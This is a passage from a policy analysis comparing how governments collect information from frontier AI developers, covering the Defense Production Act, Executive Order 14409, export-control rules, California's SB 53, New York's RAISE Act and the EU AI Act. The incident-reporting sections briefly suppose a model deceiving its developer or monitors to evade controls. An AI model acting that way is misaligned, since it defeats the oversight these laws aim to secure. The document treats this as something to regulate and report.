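It is less clear whether the secrecy clause would still apply after the Act lapsed, because the two-year period appears only in subsection (a). Section 706 would still allow prosecution for a leak that happened before the lapse. For a later leak, a prosecutor would have to argue that the ban on disclosure outlasts the power to collect information. That result would be fairer, because companies relied on the promise of secrecy when they answered, but the Act does not say so. Companies worried about the secrecy of their 2024 answers therefore have a reason to want Congress to keep renewing the Act.

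### A similar power that does not expire

Congress has also given the President a version of section 705 with no expiry date. *Data collection authority of President* (10 U.S.C. 4818) copies much of section 705's wording. Congress passed it on 23 October 1992, when the Defense Production Act had lapsed. Five days later, Congress revived the Act and backdated the change to 1 March.

| | Section 705 | 10 U.S.C. 4818 |
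|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Ends with most of the Act, plus two years for collecting information | None |
| Permitted purpose | Administering the Act, including studies of the industrial base | Administering the chapters of military law on the defense industrial base |
| Meaning of "national defense" | Includes homeland security, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness | Military and atomic energy production or construction, military aid to foreign nations, stockpiling, space and directly related activity |
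| Secrecy | Officials may disclose only if secrecy harms national defense | Same wording |

The permanent power does not mention industry studies, but a neighboring section partly makes up for this. The U.S. Code's *National technology and industrial base* requires the Secretary of Defense to assess the defense industry every year, in consultation with the Secretaries of Commerce and Energy. A questionnaire asking AI developers what they could supply to the military would easily fit within these assessments. Questions about whether a terrorist could use a chatbot to make a pathogen would be much harder to justify, because this law's definition of national defense leaves out homeland security.

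The narrower definition would also make the answers harder to disclose. An official warning power companies about a dangerous model would have to connect the warning to military production or another listed program, because citing critical infrastructure would not be enough.

BIS does not cite 10 U.S.C. 4818 as authority for its surveys. To question AI developers under that permanent law, a President would probably have to choose an official to do it and make sure the required regulations limiting the scope of inquiries were in place. This would be slower than sending another BIS survey, so the permanent power is mainly useful as a fallback if section 705 lapses completely.

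## Reporting to governments since the revocation

No published federal rule now requires American developers to tell the government that they are planning a very large training run. Since 2025, federal officials have mostly asked companies for access to finished or nearly finished models. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require reporting. The Defense Production Act has come up again in a dispute over supplying AI to the military.

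### The Pentagon's threat to use the Act

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drop its limits on how the military could use them. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials set a deadline and threatened to invoke the Act. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press article, explains the threat and notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns.

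The Pentagon wanted to compel supply. The natural tool for that is Title I, which lets the government make a company accept its orders and fill them first, so the company has to deliver a working product. The 2024 survey used section 705 to compel information, and a company that answers such a survey describes its model but keeps control of it.

Title I probably would not have worked here. Commerce's regulation on priority orders lets a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell Claude without usage limits, or that the limits were among its regular terms. The government could have replied that it was ordering the same model and objecting only to the terms.

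Section 705(d) covers only information the government obtains under section 705, so it would not have protected a model that Anthropic delivered under Title I. Anthropic would have had to rely on its contract and on general trade secret law.

The Pentagon does not appear to have carried out the threat. Instead, it labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which shut the company out of military contracts. A federal judge in California ruled that the label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported in September that an appeals court in Washington had upheld the label. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes that decision as split. Anthropic has asked the court to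 reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

This dispute could affect what companies are willing to tell the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, now decides which models qualify for the main federal review program. A developer fighting the Pentagon in court has reason to be careful about what it volunteers.

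### Testing agreements with Commerce

The voluntary testing agreements began before the revocation. In August 2024 the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading developer.

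NIST's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was formerly called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

Access to a model is in some ways better than a report about it. In 2024, BIS had to take a developer's account of its red-team tests largely on trust, while a government tester with access can repeat them. But testing requires a model, so these agreements give little early warning of planned training runs.

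CAISI has published some of its findings, including results from the tests of DeepSeek's models. Officials have since told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implements Trump's June 2026 order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The public is therefore likely to learn less from these agreements than before, even though more companies have signed them.

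### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, developers would be able to:

- ask whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", which the NSA director decides after consulting other officials
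- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to some banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. But the 30 days of early access is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government access only on 28 September would still be within the order's terms.

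The order has no computing threshold. The NSA is supposed to decide which models are covered through a classified benchmarking process that measures their advanced cyber abilities. This avoids the main weakness of the 10^26 threshold, which is that the size of a training run is a crude guide to danger. However, the NSA needs a model to test, and a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would apparently not be covered.

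The order also does not call for training plans, the ownership of model weights or the location of computing clusters, which developers had to report under the 2023 order. Companies that take part may still have to discuss some of this. The Congressional Research Service expects they could face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-team results. It also warns that participation could be patchy and that 30 days may not be long enough to identify a model's risks.

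### How the order protects what companies share

Section 705(d) does not cover access that a company grants voluntarily under the 2026 order, because the government would not be obtaining anything under section 705. Just Security notes that the order invokes no specific statute that could make the review compulsory. The order itself makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

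The details therefore depend on negotiation. The law firm WilmerHale's commentary *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* advises developers to settle what material they will hand over, how the government will handle trade secrets and model weights, and whether infrastructure companies as well as federal agencies will receive anything. A large developer with good lawyers can probably get decent terms, but a small one may have to accept whatever the government offers.

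The order's list of safeguards is still better than the quarterly rule's, which would have had companies send their plans to an ordinary email address. The Trade Secrets Act and FOIA's exemption for confidential business information should also protect much of what developers share. The remaining danger is theft, because the models and test results would be valuable to foreign intelligence services. The Congressional Research Service raises this concern about concentrating such material in federal systems.

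Classification adds a restriction that did not apply to the 2024 survey answers. If a benchmark result is classified, the developer's own engineers may need security clearances to read the government's assessment of their model. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

### A framework that only participants have seen

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House had no plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order does not require publication.

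The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News covered it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question would particularly interest a British or Japanese testing institute.

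In 2026 a developer outside the meetings can read the order but not the framework or the test that decides whether its model is covered. BIS never published its 2024 questionnaire either, but any developer could use the 2023 order to check whether it was above the computing thresholds.

In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that keeping the framework secret favors the big companies that have read it, and reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers had some representation, since Axios reports that Nvidia, then led by the open-source advocate Jensen Huang, sent staff to the August meetings. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. The Cato Institute (2026) objects to a "black-boxed" process in which outsiders will not know the criteria, the participating companies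 or the trusted partners.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because publishing the exact tests might give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models to do badly on them. It is much harder to see the harm in publishing the procedure, the confidentiality terms or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

### Critics who call it licensing

The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. In a commentary the day the order was signed, WilmerHale concluded that participating developers would still control when they released their models.

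On 12 June, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. As a result, the public lost access to both models, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, and said the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only" and worries that officials could use secret release conditions to favor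 allies or influence what models say. Adam Conner wrote both the Center's article and the October list of open questions, so they are not independent assessments.

These events show that refusing the government can harm a company, and that the government can delay a release for at least 12 days without issuing a public order. They are weaker evidence about the framework, which agencies did not finish until August. The pressure came from export-control law, which the government could have used even if Trump had never signed the order. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a permit system with no plausible statute behind it. That may be right, but the administration also had export-control law available.

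Biden's 2023 order required companies to file reports but gave Commerce no power to delay a model's release. Trump's order requires no reports, but around the same time the government persuaded one company to delay a public launch and made another withdraw two models.

### The remote-access rule

BIS has also returned to the problem of foreign developers renting American technology instead of buying it, which had prompted the cloud rule. BIS previously held that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

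A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption. A seller now needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The requirement also applies if the data center's customers have an ultimate parent headquartered there. Systems that recommend products or posts for online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

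Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For Nvidia's H100 chip:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 at 16-bit precision

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 at 8-bit precision

Unlike under the 2023 order, the owner of a cluster cannot change whether it meets the threshold by choosing a different precision. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers far smaller computing resources than the 2023 order did, including those used to run models as well as train them.

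It also adds together "linked data centers" that share work over a network, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting chips between buildings. A data center that starts serving these customers after receiving its chips will also need a license. A data center that was already serving them has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

### Export control and customer reporting

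An export control stops a transaction until the government permits it, while a duty to report lets the transaction go ahead but requires someone to tell the government about it. So BIS learns about customers from an export control only when somebody applies for a license, breaks the rule or has to meet a reporting condition.

The table compares the two rules for three invented customers. Each would exceed the November 2026 rule's computing threshold.

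| Customer | Cloud rule proposed in 2024 | Remote-access rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian start-up training a model with more than 10^26 operations on a large cluster in Virginia | Cloud provider reports the customer and the run to BIS | No license or report |
| Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia from a Malaysian provider | No report, because the provider is not American | Provider needs a license |
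| Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s in Virginia to train a small model | Provider checks and records its identity, but files no AI report | No license or report, because the data center is in the United States |

The new rule does make data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories check their customers for direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Most of what the companies find will stay in their own files, much as it would have under the cloud rule's identity checks.

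The rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Its clearest reporting condition is that buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt only if the seller reports the transaction. BIS will therefore collect some information about where American companies are building overseas data centers, but not about what they train there.

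A separate rule from January (Federal Register, 2026) requires certain applicants for chip-export licenses to list remote users who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. This is the closest current federal equivalent to the cloud rule's reports on foreign customers, but it applies only to companies seeking a license.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires Commerce to withhold license applications from the public unless the department decides that release is in the national interest, a looser standard than section 705(d)'s "national defense". Unlike section 705(d), the 2018 law also makes clear that it does not authorize officials to withhold the information from Congress.

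BIS put the remote-access rule into force before taking public comments, which are due in January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce cited the 2018 law as its authority for doing this. BIS put both the cloud and quarterly rules out for comment first, and finished neither. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), says the remote-access rule is meant to prevent companies from using rented computing to get around limits on shipping chips. It does not mention finding out who is training large models as a purpose.

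### California's SB 53

California's law, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the 2023 order. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. Before releasing a new model, all covered developers must publish a report that summarizes the model's abilities and intended uses. Those above the revenue threshold must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in this report.

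Two other kinds of report go privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the California Legislature's bill, large developers send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using a model inside the company. These are due every three months unless the developer tells the office about another reasonable schedule. Officials can learn from them about a powerful model that the company has not released and may never release. But the summaries are based on the company's own assessments and may leave out worrying findings.

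All developers above the computing threshold must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights that leads to death or injury
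- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the first item would not require the developer to report it until somebody was hurt. The 2023 order required developers to describe how they protected their weights, but it did not expressly require them to report a theft.

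Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, but the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). State officials must consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity. This arrangement is more practical than section 705(d), which left people to argue about whether Congress could see the companies' answers. It also lets the federal government learn about a serious incident from the Office of Emergency Services without asking the company.

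From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of incidents with the companies' names removed. The companies will be hard to keep anonymous because the group is small, and BIS would have had the same difficulty with published totals. If the summary mentions only one incident at a large developer, journalists will be able to narrow it down to a few companies.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments in March 2026 brought several key definitions closer to California's but kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is much shorter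 than California's.

Reports go to New York's Department of Financial Services, which will have a new office for the purpose. According to IRMI, a report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved a model in internal use. The public can also submit reports. The state's freedom of information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information whose release would seriously harm a company's competitive position, so technical details should have some protection.

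The new office may accept compliance with federal laws or guidance in place of the state's incident-reporting standard, according to Davis Polk. The June 2026 framework is unlikely to qualify because it concerns access to models before release. It is also unpublished, so state officials could hardly judge it equivalent to their own law.

If a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that an internal model has been deceiving its monitors, and immediately recognizes this as a critical safety incident, it has until 4 March to report it to New York and until 16 March to report it to California. It has no federal deadline. It will probably write one report for New York and send a fuller version to California, since 72 hours is very little time to work out what a model has been doing.

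Neither state requires notice of a planned training run. A company could start a run of 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, and the states might learn of it only from a later risk assessment, an incident or a public release.

### The European Union's notification duty

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the advance notice that the quarterly rule would have required. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will. Developers have had this duty since August 2025.

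The second trigger can come before training starts. Under Commission guidelines, developers should estimate the total number of operations before a large pre-training run, and a developer that has reserved the chips usually knows roughly what it will be. The EU duty also has no fixed filing dates, so a short run cannot fall between them as it could under the quarterly rule. But the duty covers models for the European market, so an American company may not have to notify anyone about a model it keeps for its own research.

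The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition, though the developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. Separately, the developer must assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is far above the maximum fine under section 705.

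Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, must secure it properly, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act has none of these three requirements.

European officials also have more explicit permission to share confidential information. They may exchange it with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements, and the confidentiality article does not prevent them from issuing warnings. EU law on public access to documents protects commercial interests unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. This exception is wider than one for national defense and could in principle cover a danger to consumers.

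The biggest difference is that the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, so anyone will be able to see that a listed model is subject to the rules. Commerce never confirmed the name of any company that answered its survey.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What the government receives | When | Who receives it | Compulsory? | Who else may see it |
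|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce testing agreements | Access to major new models | Before and after release | CAISI | No | Depends on the agreements; officials have reportedly paused public reports |
| 2026 federal framework | Access to models with advanced cyber abilities | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | NSA and other agencies | No, though critics doubt it | Depends on unpublished nondisclosure terms; benchmarks are classified |
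| Remote-access rule | License applications and reports on some sales to US companies | Before export, for licenses | BIS | Yes | Congress; the public only if Commerce finds a national interest |
| SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | California's emergency office, or an appropriate authority in an emergency | Yes | Legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies |
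| SB 53, internal use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's emergency office | Yes, for large developers | Exempt from public-records requests |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | New York's financial regulator | Yes | Public access is subject to protection for trade secrets |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model passes, or will pass, 10^25 operations | Within two weeks | European Commission | Yes | National authorities and some foreign regulators; the public sees a list of models |

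None of these schemes requires the owner of a large computing cluster in the United States to report it. The quarterly rule would have required an owner to report acquiring one.

### Proposals for new reporting laws

Congress has several legislative proposals to consider. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency, assessments and security testing. It also asks whether Congress wants to keep relying on voluntary cooperation.

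The Center for American Progress names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with some of the problems it sees in the federal review of models. The Center would let a President temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but would require disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The duty to disclose would apply to the government as well as to companies, so officials who asked a company to hold back a model might have to say so publicly.

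In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose the role of AI in building new models. This would be useful to know because a company whose models do most of its research might improve them faster than outsiders expect. The number of training operations does not show AI's role, since it is the same whether people or AI agents designed the run. That role would also be difficult to measure consistently. One company might report the share of its code that AI wrote and another the share of experiments that AI chose, and the two figures would not be comparable.

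Amodei outlined a much larger plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Officials could block a training run only if they knew about it beforehand, so the plan would need advance notice like the quarterly rule's, with a firmer deadline for unplanned runs. The waiting period would need an additional report to the government when a model became good enough to trigger it, because a company can start using a model for research long before releasing it. An evaluator inside the company could make that report, but only if the law settled what the evaluator could say and to whom.
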